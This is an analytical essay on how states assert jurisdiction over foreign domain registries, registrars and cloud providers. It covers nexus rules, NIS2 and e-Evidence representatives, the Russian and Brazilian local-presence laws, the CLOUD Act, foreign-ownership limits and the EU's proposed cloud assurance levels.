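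ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) adds that the percentages are correlations and do not establish cause. It contrasts Denmark's .dk with .cn. Both registries check identity, but .dk has little abuse and .cn remains among the most abused domains. The quality of the checks, or conditions in the wider market, must explain some of the difference. The INFERMAL sample had 260 malicious .us names, the most of any country-code domain, despite the .us nexus rule. This is a raw count and .us is a large domain, but the result is consistent with Interisle's findings.

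Liu and colleagues (2011), as summarised by Nosyk and colleagues, studied an earlier case in China, where the .cn registry began to demand formal documents from individuals. Spam names under .cn fell sharply, but the registry had also raised the minimum price from between 12 and 15 cents to $10. That increase alone could have driven away spammers, who buy names in bulk and soon discard them, so the study can't show how much the paperwork contributed. The change protected .cn's reputation, but the spammers switched to other domains, so the effect on spam worldwide must have been smaller than the fall in .cn suggests, and may have been nil.

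Recent figures for .us have a similar flaw. The registry reported in February 2026 that abuse had fallen by 53% in a year and that it had deleted more than 8,000 names for nexus failures in the last quarter of 2025 (Registry Services, *1Q-26 usTLD Stakeholder Meeting Agenda & Minutes*, 2026). But new registrations that month were 82.3% lower than a year before, and phishers mostly use new names. The drop in registrations could therefore have reduced abuse even if enforcing the nexus rule had no effect.

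The nexus deletions also explain little of the domain's decline. *Shrinking .us TLD is up for grabs* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the number of .us names fell from 2,575,574 to 2,175,340 in the six months to January 2026. All the nexus deletions of 2025 equal less than a tenth of that drop.

### Trustees and the person behind the name

A foreign buyer who lacks a local connection can often pay for one. Ku's *Register domains without a local presence* describes such a service from DNSimple, a company that sells and manages domain names. The customer ticks a box at checkout and pays an annual fee, and a trustee with a local presence meets the registry's conditions "on paper" for domains such as Brazil's .com.br. The customer still owns the name and controls its technical settings, renewal and transfer. The customer can also change the registered holder's details later without repeating the local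 eligibility checks.

If a company in Kenya uses the service to run a shop under .com.br and cheats its Brazilian customers, the Brazilian authorities have a local trustee to contact, who may be able to pass on a complaint or help identify the company. But the trustee doesn't run the shop or hold its money, and Ku mentions no duty to answer for what the company does. An order to suspend the name could go straight to the registry, which would stop the shop more reliably and wouldn't require a trustee. The authorities would still have no power over the person responsible, which a residence rule appears to promise.

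Trustees who are not liable for their customers' conduct mostly satisfy a formality. A state could change this by making them liable, which would give them a reason to find out who their customers are, refuse the riskier ones and charge the rest more.

Canada takes the opposite approach. According to *CA domain policies*, OpenSRS's guidance for resellers, CIRA's agreement with holders forbids trustee services. The holder itself must therefore have the connection to Canada, which excludes honest foreign businesses that would pay for a local contact. The rule's effect also depends on whether the registry can identify the actual holder, since a criminal willing to give a false Canadian address doesn't need a trustee.

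The US government has recently begun to focus on the companies that sell domain names. In its 2026 tender for the .us contract, NTIA, the Commerce Department agency in charge of the domain, invited bidders to propose "creative approaches" to enforcing the nexus rule (NTIA, 2026). Identity Digital won the contract and will replace Registry Services by the end of June 2027.

The new terms for .us require every registrar to obtain a new accreditation within a year, according to Domain Brief's *Identity Digital übernimmt .us, alle Registrare müssen sich neu akkreditieren* (2026). A registrar must be a US company, have a US subsidiary or hold a licence to do business in the country. Foreign registrars also need a US address for receiving legal papers, and all registrars need enough staff to check compliance with the domain's rules. A registrar that fails to meet these requirements can lose its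 accreditation, and its customers' names will then move to another registrar. Murphy warned in *As GoDaddy loses .us to Identity Digital* (2026) that the new terms could also put some holders at risk.

A registrar is more useful to hold responsible than a trustee because it has billing records and controls the domain name. But the same contract removes holders' details from the public web and allows their release only on request, which will make it harder for outsiders to spot a false claim of nexus.

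## Duties to have an establishment or a representative in the country

The new .us terms require registrars to have a company or licence in the United States and an address for legal papers. These are two different duties, but laws on foreign providers often do not clearly distinguish them from each other or from a third duty.

A duty to be established requires the provider to do business from the country through a lasting arrangement, such as a branch or subsidiary. A duty to appoint a representative is lighter, since one local law firm can accept orders for many foreign clients. A duty to keep staff or assets within reach would require people or property that officials could act against if the provider disobeyed. Legislators seldom write this last duty into law because they expect an establishment to bring staff and money with it, but a subsidiary can consist of one employee and a rented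 desk. A provider with no local office may still have assets within reach, because local advertisers may owe it millions and a court can seize that debt.

### One supervisor under NIS2

The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 requires organisations in important sectors to manage cybersecurity risks and report serious incidents. Article 26, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, determines which member state supervises each organisation. Most organisations answer to the state where they are established. Telecoms operators answer to every state where they provide services, while registries, registrars, cloud providers and data centre operators answer only to the state where they have their main establishment.

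To count as established in the EU, a provider must actually do business there through "stable arrangements". The location of its servers does not decide the matter. Three tests, applied in order, then identify the main establishment:

1. It is in the member state where the provider predominantly takes its decisions about managing cybersecurity risks. This will usually be where it has its central administration in the EU.
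2. If no such state can be identified, or the provider takes those decisions outside the EU, it is in the state where the provider carries out its cybersecurity operations.
3. If that does not settle it, it is in the state where the provider has its largest establishment in the EU by number of employees.

For a registry, the first test will normally be enough. EURid runs .eu from Belgium, so Belgium presumably supervises it. The supervisor of a cloud provider can be harder to determine. Suppose an American company makes its security decisions in Seattle and operates in the EU through branches, with a security operations centre in Dublin, a much larger sales office in Munich and servers in Sweden. The first test fails because the decisions are made in the United States. Under the second, Ireland supervises the company because its security operations are in Dublin, regardless of the staff in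 Munich and the servers in Sweden. If the company divided its security operations evenly between Dublin and Warsaw, the third test, based on staff numbers, would make Germany the supervisor. A company can therefore influence who supervises it by moving a fairly small team.

A provider that offers services in the EU but has no establishment there must designate a representative in one of the member states where it offers them. That state then supervises the provider. Taking orders in a European language or currency may count as offering services, but merely having a website that Europeans can open does not. An American registry that markets a generic domain to Europeans would probably need a representative. Canada's registry is a harder case because a German company can hold a .ca name through a Canadian trademark, but a few such holders would probably not show that the registry planned to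 serve Europeans.

If the provider doesn't appoint a representative, any member state where it provides services may take legal action against it. It could then face 27 authorities instead of one, which is a serious risk for a company with European revenue but a much weaker threat to a company with no assets in the EU. Even if the provider does appoint a representative, authorities can still take legal action against it directly.

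When a provider has a single supervisor, its oversight depends on that one state. By March 2026, 22 of the 27 member states had put NIS2 into national law, according to Skadden's *European Commission Announces Potential NIS2 Cybersecurity Reform With Implementation Well Underway* (2026). France's National Assembly passed its bill only in November, two years late, and both chambers still had to agree on a final text, according to Alliancy's *NIS 2 : l'Assemblée adopte enfin la loi qui impose la cybersécurité*. Until they do, a cloud provider with its main establishment in Paris is not subject to any national NIS2 law. Article 26 lets other member states act against such a provider only within the limits of a request for assistance.

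### Companies, groups and the 2026 proposal

Large cloud providers are usually groups of companies, but Article 26 applies to an "entity". Italy's cybersecurity authority, ACN, takes this to mean each separate legal entity. An Italian subsidiary that sells cloud services therefore falls under Italian jurisdiction, even if a sister company in Dublin makes the security decisions for the whole group. Rinaldi (2026) explained in *NIS2* that Italian companies that had relied on a sister company's decisions and not registered in 2025 had to register by 28 February 2026.

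Rinaldi, a lawyer in Milan, accepts that ACN's reading appears to fit the directive but objects to the result. Subsidiaries have to justify security choices they often did not make, to several authorities whose national rules differ. Two groups could offer identical services and face quite different supervision because one opened branches across Europe and the other set up subsidiaries.

The group reading has more support than Rinaldi acknowledges. Under Recital 114, when a group supplies the service, the controlling company's main establishment counts as that of the whole group. Under the same recital, the choice between a branch and a subsidiary does not determine whether a provider is established somewhere. Recitals can guide the interpretation of an article but can't override it, so ACN's position is defensible. However, it brings back much of the duplication that the rule was meant to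 remove.

Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, asks legislators to let a controlling company register and report for its whole group. DIGITALEUROPE, another industry group, calls for more uniform rules on main establishment in *Fixing certification supply chains and critical entities* (2026).

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in January, would leave the three tests unchanged and add some airlines to the organisations they cover. It would also have ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, recommend joint examination teams for riskier cross-border providers, which could make supervision less dependent on one state.

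The larger change is that every "essential or important entity" that offers services in the EU without being established there would need a representative. Skadden gives banks and certain manufacturers as examples of entities that would be added. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Proposes Targeted Amendments to NIS2 to Simplify Compliance* (2026) calls the wording unclear. The current duty expressly covers domain registrars, but the new wording, read literally, may unintentionally exempt some foreign ones. Elsewhere in the proposal, the Commission lists domain registration companies separately from essential and important entities, which suggests that some of them are neither.

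Legislators have time to correct this. Member states were due to start examining the NIS2 amendments only at the end of May, according to the Council of the European Union's *Progress report* (2026). In August the European Parliament's lead lawmaker was still setting out priorities for the wider cybersecurity package (Tar, *Supply chains, certification key to EU cyber law overhaul, lead lawmaker says*, 2026). The EU had not announced any adoption by early December.

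### An address for criminal evidence

NIS2 gives a provider one supervisor for its security, but a prosecutor who wants to know who registered a fraudulent web shop needs somebody who will hand over the record quickly. Under the EU's e-Evidence rules, which began to apply on 18 August 2026, an authority in one member state can send an order directly to a provider's designated establishment or legal representative in another. Previously, the request would normally have gone through the second state's authorities.

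The *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) requires a provider established in the EU to designate one of its establishments as the addressee. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a legal representative, which may be a person or a firm. The directive covers domain registries, registrars, services that hide a registrant's identity, cloud hosting, and regional registries for IP addresses, including RIPE NCC. It exempts providers that operate only within their home member state.

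A foreign provider is covered if people in the EU can use its service and it has a "substantial connection" to the Union. Targeting a member state establishes that connection, as under NIS2, but so does having a significant number of users there. A hosting company that never sought European customers could therefore need a representative if many Europeans signed up.

Mondaq's *EU E-Evidence* (2026) explains that the type of addressee depends on where the company that contracts with the customer is established, not on where its parent is. Denmark does not take part in the underlying rules on evidence, so a Danish provider that offers services in Sweden has to appoint a legal representative as if it came from outside the EU, according to Mondaq's *The Clock Is Ticking* (2026).

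Providers may locate the addressee for orders in any participating member state where they offer services or are established. No state may insist on a representative on its own territory. The addressee receives orders from all the participating states, so a registrar with a representative in Ireland might receive an order from a Polish prosecutor for a customer's name and payment details. Under NIS2, by contrast, the representative's location determines which single state supervises the provider.

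According to Reed Smith (2026), the provider has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency. An authority can also order the provider to preserve data for 60 days, extendable once by 30, while the authority prepares a request for it. A provider that disobeys an order can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover. The directive leaves each member state to set the penalty for the separate offence of not appointing an addressee.

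The representative must have the powers and resources to comply, and shares liability with the provider for non-compliance. Neither can use poor communication with the other as an excuse. The trustees who provide foreigners with a Brazilian address appear to have no such liability. The EU's AI Act also requires some AI developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative.

According to the directive's recitals, penalties should "under no circumstances" result in a ban on the service, even a temporary one. Fines may be enough for a provider with European income, but a provider that has no assets in the EU and appoints no representative could leave them unpaid and continue to serve Europeans.

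There is little evidence yet of how well the system works, partly because many states were late in adopting the directive. In March 2026 the Commission opened proceedings against 22 member states that had not reported putting all of it into national law, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The EU's e-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August* (2026). Ireland was among them, according to the European Commission's *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives*. Its delay matters more than most because so many technology companies have their European base there, which is why The Irish Times' *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre* (2026) predicted that the country would be central to the new system. Portugal published its law two days after the rules took effect and gave providers six months to appoint an addressee, according to The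 Portugal Brief's *A New Law Lets Judicial Authorities Anywhere in the EU Demand Data* (2026).

### Russia, Brazil and the hostage argument

From January 2022, Russia required the owners of some foreign websites and apps to have a full establishment in the country: a branch, a representative office or a subsidiary. The July 2021 law applied to services with more than 500,000 daily users in Russia that also met a further condition, such as carrying advertising aimed at Russians. If the owners refused, the regulator, Roskomnadzor, could ban advertising on the service, stop payments to it, and eventually slow it down or block it.

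Critics call such requirements hostage-taking laws. They argue that a company can refuse an abusive order when all its staff are abroad, but will probably give in if the police can arrest an employee. The employee may have had no part in the decision and may be unable to carry out the order personally.

The best-known evidence comes from September 2021. As voting began in Russia's parliamentary election, Apple and Google removed from their stores an app that allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny used to recommend candidates. Russian officials had threatened to prosecute the companies' local staff. The Washington Post reported in March 2022 that agents had gone to the Moscow home of a senior Google executive and given her 24 hours to have the app removed or face prison. Google moved her to a hotel, but the agents found her there.

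This strongly supports the claim that staff can become hostages, but it does not show what effect the 2021 law had. The duty to open an office had not yet taken effect when the threats were made, and they worked because the companies already had employees in Moscow. The duty had then been in force for less than two months when Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine changed conditions for these companies. In March 2022 Russia blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. Google's Russian subsidiary filed for bankruptcy that year after the authorities seized its bank account. It is reasonable to infer that the law would have put more people at risk by requiring more companies to have offices, but we can't tell from these events how many more.

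X, formerly Twitter, made a similar complaint about Brazil. Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge, had ordered it to block accounts as part of investigations into disinformation and attacks on democratic institutions, and X had refused some of the orders. On 17 August 2024 it announced that it was closing its Brazilian office because Moraes had threatened its legal representative with arrest. The service remained available to Brazilians. On 28 August the court gave X 24 hours to name a new representative, and two days later Moraes suspended the service nationwide. The service resumed on 8 October, after X appointed a representative, blocked the accounts and paid its fines.

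Defenders of these duties reply that a court order has no effect if nobody can be made to obey it. Brazil's experience seems to support them, since X had kept its Brazilian users while removing the people whom a court could hold responsible, which left nobody in Brazil who would suffer if X disobeyed. The court could still tell X about the order without a representative, and did so by publishing the 24-hour demand on X itself, in a post that tagged the company's owner, Elon Musk.

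The suspension explains X's return better than the legal duty to have a representative does, because X ignored that duty until it lost access to the market. The court also put pressure on X by freezing the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company, and it took money from both companies to cover X's fines. This raised a different fairness problem from the threat of arrest, because Starlink was a separate company that had not been accused of ignoring the orders to block accounts. Still, the money was more useful to the court than an employee would have been.

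Losing a market won't make every company comply. In February 2025 Moraes suspended Rumble, a much smaller video platform, for having no representative in Brazil. Rumble had just sued him in a Florida court.

A state does need some way to make a provider comply, as the defenders argue, but it can do this without exposing an individual to prison. It can let a firm act as representative, limit the punishment for a provider's disobedience to financial penalties, and allow an appeal to an independent court before they take effect. The e-Evidence rules include some of these protections. They allow a firm to serve as representative, and they exclude criminal offences from the liability that the representative shares with the provider. Such limits protect staff only where officials respect them. In a country where the police can threaten an executive at home without a court's approval, a company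 that wants to be able to refuse orders has good reason to keep no employees there.

### Trade agreements that forbid local presence

Some states have agreed not to impose these duties on one another's service suppliers. Under Article 15.6 of the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, a party may not require a service supplier from another party to have a representative office or an enterprise in its territory, or to be resident there, as a condition for supplying a service across the border. Article 10.6 of the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and the UK, is nearly identical. If Mexico copied Russia's law and applied it to American platforms, it would breach the USMCA unless an exception applied.

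The exceptions are broad:

- **Listed measures.** Each party can keep existing laws that it lists in an annex, and can reserve whole sectors or activities in which it may adopt new restrictions.
- **Excluded subjects.** The clauses do not apply to government procurement or to services supplied in the exercise of governmental authority. Financial services have a separate chapter.
- **General exceptions.** A party can take measures necessary to maintain public order, or to enforce laws that are themselves consistent with the agreement, including laws on fraud and privacy. It must not use them for arbitrary discrimination or as disguised protection.
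- **Security.** A party can take measures that it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests. This wording leaves much of the judgement to the government that relies on it.

A government that required a local office for criminal investigations would probably invoke the exception for enforcing its laws. It would then have to show that the office was necessary, and the other side could argue that a representative would be less restrictive. It is less clear whether the clauses forbid a duty to appoint a representative. A law firm that accepts orders for a foreign client is not obviously the client's "representative office", and hiring the firm does not make the client resident.

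A Canadian registrar could argue that the .us registrar terms violate the USMCA by requiring it to form a US subsidiary. The US government could answer that a licence to do business satisfies the terms and doesn't require an office, or that the terms come from a private operator's contract. The registrar could not itself bring a case under the services chapter and would have to persuade the Canadian government to complain.

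Russia, Brazil and the EU belong to neither agreement, so these clauses would not have affected the cases above. The EU does restrain its own members in a similar way. Before the e-Evidence Directive, some had begun to require providers to have a representative on their territory, which would have left a small hosting company paying for several. The directive forbids these separate requirements and instead lets every participating state send its orders to one addressee. The trade agreements forbid states from requiring a local office but do not provide anyone else to receive a court's order, so a state that gives up the requirement still has to ask the provider's home government for help.

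## Cloud services: where data is kept, who owns the provider and who runs it

Many countries also have data localisation rules, which require data to be stored within their borders. Some countries want their own officials to have access to the data, and others want to keep it from foreign governments.

In April 2018, India's central bank ordered payment companies to store data about Indian payments only in India, so that its supervisors could inspect it. In 2021 it barred American Express and Mastercard from taking on new customers there because they had not complied, and it lifted both bans in 2022 after they did. The rule worked because the companies needed the bank's permission to do business in India.

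Keeping data from foreign governments is harder. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency collected data from American internet companies on a large scale. Politicians in several countries responded by calling for local storage, but an American company remains subject to American law wherever it puts its servers.

### Microsoft's Dublin server and the CLOUD Act

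In December 2013, a US judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but not the emails, which were on a server in Dublin. The company stored customers' emails near where they said they lived when they signed up, and did not check whether this was true.

The government argued that it did not matter where the emails were stored, because Microsoft's staff could retrieve them from the United States. Microsoft replied that the search would take place in Ireland, so the United States should ask the Irish authorities for help under a treaty. In July 2016 a federal appeals court agreed with Microsoft, because the Stored Communications Act of 1986 did not say that its warrants applied abroad, and American courts presume that a law applies only within the United States unless Congress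 indicates otherwise.

The ruling made a warrant's reach depend on facts that had little to do with the crime. An American suspect could put emails out of reach by claiming to live in Ireland. Google automatically moved pieces of customers' files between data centres, so investigators might not have known which country to ask. Congress settled the matter in March 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act while the Supreme Court was considering the case. The government then obtained a new warrant under the act, and the Court dismissed the case.

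The CLOUD Act requires a provider to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. A US court has to decide whether it has jurisdiction over the provider, whether the provider controls the data and whether the order is valid. A European-owned provider can also fall under the jurisdiction of US courts if it does enough business in the United States.

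Investigators still need a judge to find probable cause before they can read someone's emails, and the Act does not require a provider to decrypt data for which it has no key. A provider can challenge an order under a special procedure, but only if the customer is neither American nor a US resident and complying would risk breaking the law of a country that has a data-access agreement with the United States. The UK and Australia were the first to sign one. If the country has no such agreement, the provider can only ask the judge to take the conflict with foreign law into account.

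*Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (Ruohonen, Stark and colleagues, 2026) concludes that where the infrastructure is located may not matter much to a cloud customer. This is right about legal orders to hand over data, which is why Microsoft's French legal director could not give the Senate a guarantee against them. But location still determines who can seize or disconnect the servers.

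Governments also worry that a foreign provider will cut them off. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped its services to the court. That July, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU put Nayara under sanctions. It restored them within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. Storing its data in India would not have helped Nayara, because a provider can lock a customer out of a server wherever it is.

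### Ownership rules in China and France

Both problems arise from a foreign state's power over the company, so some governments have regulated who owns the provider. In China, a cloud provider needs a telecoms licence that foreign companies have generally been unable to get, so they supply their technology to a Chinese partner that holds one. 21Vianet runs Microsoft's Azure service in China and signs the contracts with customers. Amazon works with two partners, and in 2017 it sold the equipment for its Beijing cloud to one of them, Sinnet, for up to 2 billion yuan (about $300 million).

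The rule strengthens the Chinese state's access to user data. In February 2018 Apple transferred the iCloud accounts of its users in mainland China to a company owned by the government of Guizhou province, and moved the encryption keys to China. The Chinese authorities could then use Chinese law to get a user's data instead of going through the American legal system. Since 2024 China has been testing a looser rule, which lets wholly foreign-owned companies run data centres in parts of Beijing and Shanghai and in Hainan and Shenzhen.

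France is mainly concerned with other states' laws. Since 2022, its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has limited foreign ownership of cloud providers that seek its security qualification, SecNumCloud. A provider must have its seat in the EU and keep customer data there. No single non-EU shareholder may hold more than 24% of its capital or votes, and non-EU shareholders together may hold no more than 39%. Any foreign supplier must also be technically unable to access the data.

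American technology can still qualify if a European company runs it. S3NS, controlled by the French defence group Thales, offers a cloud built on Google's software and obtained the qualification in December 2025. Orange and Capgemini set up a similar company, Bleu, to run Microsoft's software. These arrangements resemble 21Vianet's, but the French rule applies to a much smaller part of the market. Providers may sell cloud services in France without SecNumCloud, and only certain users, such as state bodies with particularly sensitive data, must choose a service with this kind of protection.

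### The EU's four assurance levels

France wanted similar limits in an EU-wide certification scheme for cloud security, but member states could not agree on them and the EU has not adopted the scheme. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, addresses ownership in a separate law on public purchasing. According to the proposal, EU providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, while three companies from outside the EU hold more than 70%.

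The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) sets out the criteria for four levels, and providers would have to qualify for one of them to sell cloud services to public bodies. All four levels require the provider to have an establishment in the EU, and each includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | What must be in the EU | Control from outside the EU | Staff | Who checks |
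|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data | Allowed | No citizenship rule | The provider itself |
| 2 | Also staff and technical support | Allowed, with safeguards against foreign access, disruption and sanctions | EU citizens if the public body asks for them | Independent auditor |
| 3 | As level 2 | Forbidden, unless the Commission has recognised the country | EU citizens | Independent auditor |
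| 4 | As level 2 | Forbidden, and no foreign company may control the software's development | EU citizens | Independent auditor |

Even level 1 would probably exclude Chinese-owned clouds. A foreign-controlled provider must guarantee that its home country does not require it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has required such reporting by law since 2021.

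Level 2 may be harder for American companies to meet than it looks, because they would have to show that they have prevented a foreign state from getting at customer data, although the CLOUD Act can oblige them to hand it over. They would have to make themselves technically unable to comply with the Act, for example by leaving the encryption keys with the customer. FleishmanHillard's *Beyond the headlines* (2026) reports that the CLOUD Act has raised doubts about whether the large American providers could pass a level 3 audit. The wording of the criteria raises the same doubt about level 2.

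At level 3, staff involved in providing the service must be EU citizens. The guidance for auditors says these staff could include anyone with access to the systems, customer support workers and the people who manage the company. The rule would exclude a Swiss engineer who has lived in Lyon for twenty years but allow a French citizen who also holds a Chinese passport. The guidance also tells auditors to check whether the provider could supply EU citizens if a public body requested them, which fits level 2, where citizenship is optional, but is inconsistent with the level 3 requirement.

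The exception for foreign owners at level 3 depends on the owner's country. Under Article 18 (the annex cites Article 19 by mistake), the Commission could recognise a country that meets six conditions:

1. The EU has found its protection of personal data adequate.
2. It has no power over the provider that conflicts with the EU's limits on foreign access to non-personal data.
3. It cannot make the provider disrupt a service, or enforce sanctions that are not legitimate under EU or national law.
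4. It does not obstruct the supply of the latest technology.
5. Its market is open to EU cloud services.
6. It gives EU-controlled cloud services equivalent access to its public contracts.

The United States would have great difficulty meeting the conditions on this list. The EU's adequacy decision for the United States covers only companies that have signed up to a set of privacy rules, and the country has the CLOUD Act, wide sanctions powers and export controls on advanced chips. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has indicated that the CLOUD Act makes the stricter levels "difficult to reach", according to Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*. If read literally, the conditions could also be a problem for allies such as Japan and the UK, which have their own sanctions and export controls.

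Each member state would assess which public services need which level. Services that matter for public order, in areas such as health, energy and defence, would need at least level 2, and the rest level 1. The Commission could overrule an assessment. A public body that had to change provider would have at most twelve months to do so. Public bodies could buy outside the system if no suitable service existed, if a similar tender in the past year had failed or if compliance would cost too much.

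The Commission expects only 1% of public services to need level 4, the strictest level. On its assumptions, about 70% of existing public-sector workloads would sit at level 1, according to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans*. The commercial effect therefore depends mostly on how member states divide the rest between level 2, which foreign companies may be able to reach, and level 3, which most cannot. Inside Global Tech warns that states could classify the same activity differently and public bodies may put off moving to the cloud until the assessments are finished.

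### Parliament and Council

The European Parliament's two lead negotiators, Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, presented a draft report on 11 November 2026. According to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026), they kept the four levels but criticised how providers would obtain them. They fear "label shopping", with some reason. A provider would choose its own auditor and apply to the authority of the member state where it is established, so it could look for a lenient one. Other states would have 60 days to object, and the Commission could settle a dispute. The negotiators want common standards and accredited auditors instead of relying on these checks.

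The committees plan to vote in mid-March 2027 and the full Parliament in April. The Council, which represents the member states, had not announced a common position by early December 2026. Τα Νέα's *Παπαστεργίου* (2026) reports that at a meeting of telecoms ministers on 1 December, the Greek minister, Dimitris Papastergiou, supported more European control "without isolationism" and asked for data centres to be spread evenly across the EU. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a text, with adoption targeted for late 2027.

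Opinion on the proposal divides roughly by where organisations are based. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) found support among several EU organisations, while critics, mostly from outside the EU, called the proposal discriminatory. European cloud companies have a commercial interest in it. In *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy* (2026), their trade association, CISPE, welcomed the definitions at level 3 and above but complained of loopholes for subcontractors. The criteria at levels 3 and 4 cover only subcontractors that deal directly with the provider and may need access to classified or sensitive information, so they would not cover a subcontractor's own suppliers.

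### Sovereign clouds from American companies

American providers have responded with special services for Europe. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. German companies with EU citizens as managing directors run it, and Amazon designed it to keep working if it is cut off from the rest of Amazon's network. Microsoft has promised to fight in court any order to suspend its European services, and lets customers hold their own encryption keys. Google provides the software for partners such as S3NS.

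The European Commission says in the proposal that such offers "do not address the core sovereignty issues". This is partly true of Amazon's service, because Amazon still owns the German companies and an American court can still give Amazon orders. But the design could make an order harder to carry out. If the local managers refused to cooperate and the American staff had no access, Amazon would have to replace the managers before it could comply. That would take time and attract attention, so the design offers more protection against a sudden shutdown than an ordinary contract does, though it would not stop a determined government.

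Under the proposal's wording, Amazon's cloud could reach level 2 if an auditor accepted its safeguards, but not level 3 unless the Commission recognised the United States. S3NS has a better chance of reaching level 3 because Thales controls it, but it could not reach level 4 while Google decides how the software develops.

### Digital escorts at the Pentagon

Rules about staff have a different weakness, because cloud providers may rely on engineers abroad. The US Defense Department required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft, one of its main cloud providers, had many engineers abroad. In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain the department's systems.

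Microsoft had met the requirement by using "digital escorts", US citizens with security clearances. Engineers in China worked out how to fix a problem and sent the commands to an escort, who entered them into the Pentagon's cloud. The escorts were supposed to make sure that the commands did no harm, but many knew far less about the software than the engineers. Some were former soldiers with little coding experience who earned little more than the minimum wage. One escort told ProPublica that the escorts had to trust the engineers because they could not tell whether a command was malicious.

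Only eligible people accessed the system directly, as the rule required. But the expertise, and therefore much of the practical control, was in China, where the law can oblige citizens to assist the intelligence services. This exposed the systems to risk, though ProPublica did not report that anyone had used the arrangement to steal data or cause damage.

Microsoft said within days that it had stopped using engineers in China for this work, and the Pentagon opened an investigation. In December 2025 Congress used the annual defence policy law to require the Pentagon to keep people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from having direct or indirect access to its cloud systems. The ban covers engineers who dictate commands to an escort, because that is indirect access. But it depends on where people are, so it would still allow an escort to enter commands from an engineer in any other country.

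Microsoft's European offer includes a similar arrangement, called Data Guardian. When an engineer outside Europe needs access to a customer's system, an employee who lives in Europe approves the session, watches it and can end it. A tamper-resistant log records the session. How well this arrangement protects customers depends on whether the employee understands the engineer's work well enough to notice a harmful command.

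The EU proposal deals with this better than a citizenship rule alone would. From level 2 upwards, technical support must start and finish inside the EU, which would appear to rule out an engineer dictating commands from elsewhere. Auditors would also examine access logs and job descriptions. But a provider that employs only EU citizens may still install updates written by engineers in Seattle. To address this, the proposal provides for source code audits of security-relevant components at levels 2 and 3, which require the skills that the escorts lacked.

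### Does only domestic ownership protect against foreign orders?

Supporters of strict ownership rules argue roughly as follows:

1. A state can order a company under its jurisdiction to disclose data or stop a service.
2. An order to a parent company also affects its foreign subsidiaries, because the parent controls them.
3. The parent will obey, since disobedience would cost it more at home than a broken promise would cost it abroad.
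4. Contracts, local staff and encryption cannot reliably prevent this.
5. A provider with domestic owners is not exposed to such orders.

For data, the CLOUD Act makes the first two premises hard to dispute. The third is usually true in the end, although Microsoft resisted the warrant for the Dublin emails for more than four years, until Congress changed the law.

The fourth claim is too sweeping. If a ministry encrypts its archive and keeps the only key, the provider can hand over only unreadable data. This works well for storage but less well for services that have to process the data, such as email search or payroll, because the provider's machines normally need to read it. Some chips can keep data encrypted while they work on it, but the customer then has to trust the chip maker. Encryption also does not prevent a provider from switching a service off.

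The fifth premise is false as it stands, because a provider under European control can still face foreign orders for data it keeps in Europe. In 2024 Canadian police obtained an order requiring OVHcloud, a French company, to hand over data linked to four IP addresses on servers in France, Britain and Australia. A judge in Ontario upheld the order in September 2025 because the company did business in Canada, even though French law forbids companies to supply such evidence outside official channels. OVHcloud contested the ruling. The EU proposal asks European providers to separate themselves from their subsidiaries abroad. This might prevent a foreign subsidiary from retrieving data, but it would not stop a foreign court from ordering the parent to hand it over. A provider could avoid the risk entirely only by staying out of foreign markets, which would make it smaller and probably more expensive.

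Critics also point out that a European cloud still runs on foreign chips and software. FleishmanHillard reports the view that no provider can reach level 4 without full control of its chips. This is wrong, because the proposal's annex leaves hardware out of the criteria. Dependence on foreign chips would still limit what level 4 achieves to some extent, since the United States could stop the sale of new chips even to a provider with the highest rating. But a chip maker cannot normally read a customer's files, and the chips already delivered would keep working, so the provider would have months or years to adapt. Foreign software creates a more immediate risk. S3NS could run Google's software for a time after losing contact with Google, but it would become less secure without updates.

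The objection about supply is more serious. If European providers have 15% of the market, a rule that excludes most others leaves public bodies with fewer services and possibly higher prices. It could also push them towards a provider with weaker defences against hackers, who threaten most public bodies more often than American prosecutors do. Supporters answer that guaranteed public demand would help European companies grow, and that few services would need the strictest levels. Both replies are reasonable, but the exceptions for cost and lack of supply suggest that the Commission expects shortages.

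Ruohonen and colleagues measure a customer's exposure as σ = α × β × ζ, where α is the share of a system's components that run on a particular cloud, β is how hard it would be to leave, and ζ is how far foreign law applies. Each runs from 0 to 1. If a tax office has eight of its ten components on an American cloud, with β at 0.9 and ζ at 0.5, its exposure is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36. Moving four of those components to a provider not subject to foreign law would cut it to 0.18, as would a change in the cloud provider's ownership that halved ζ.

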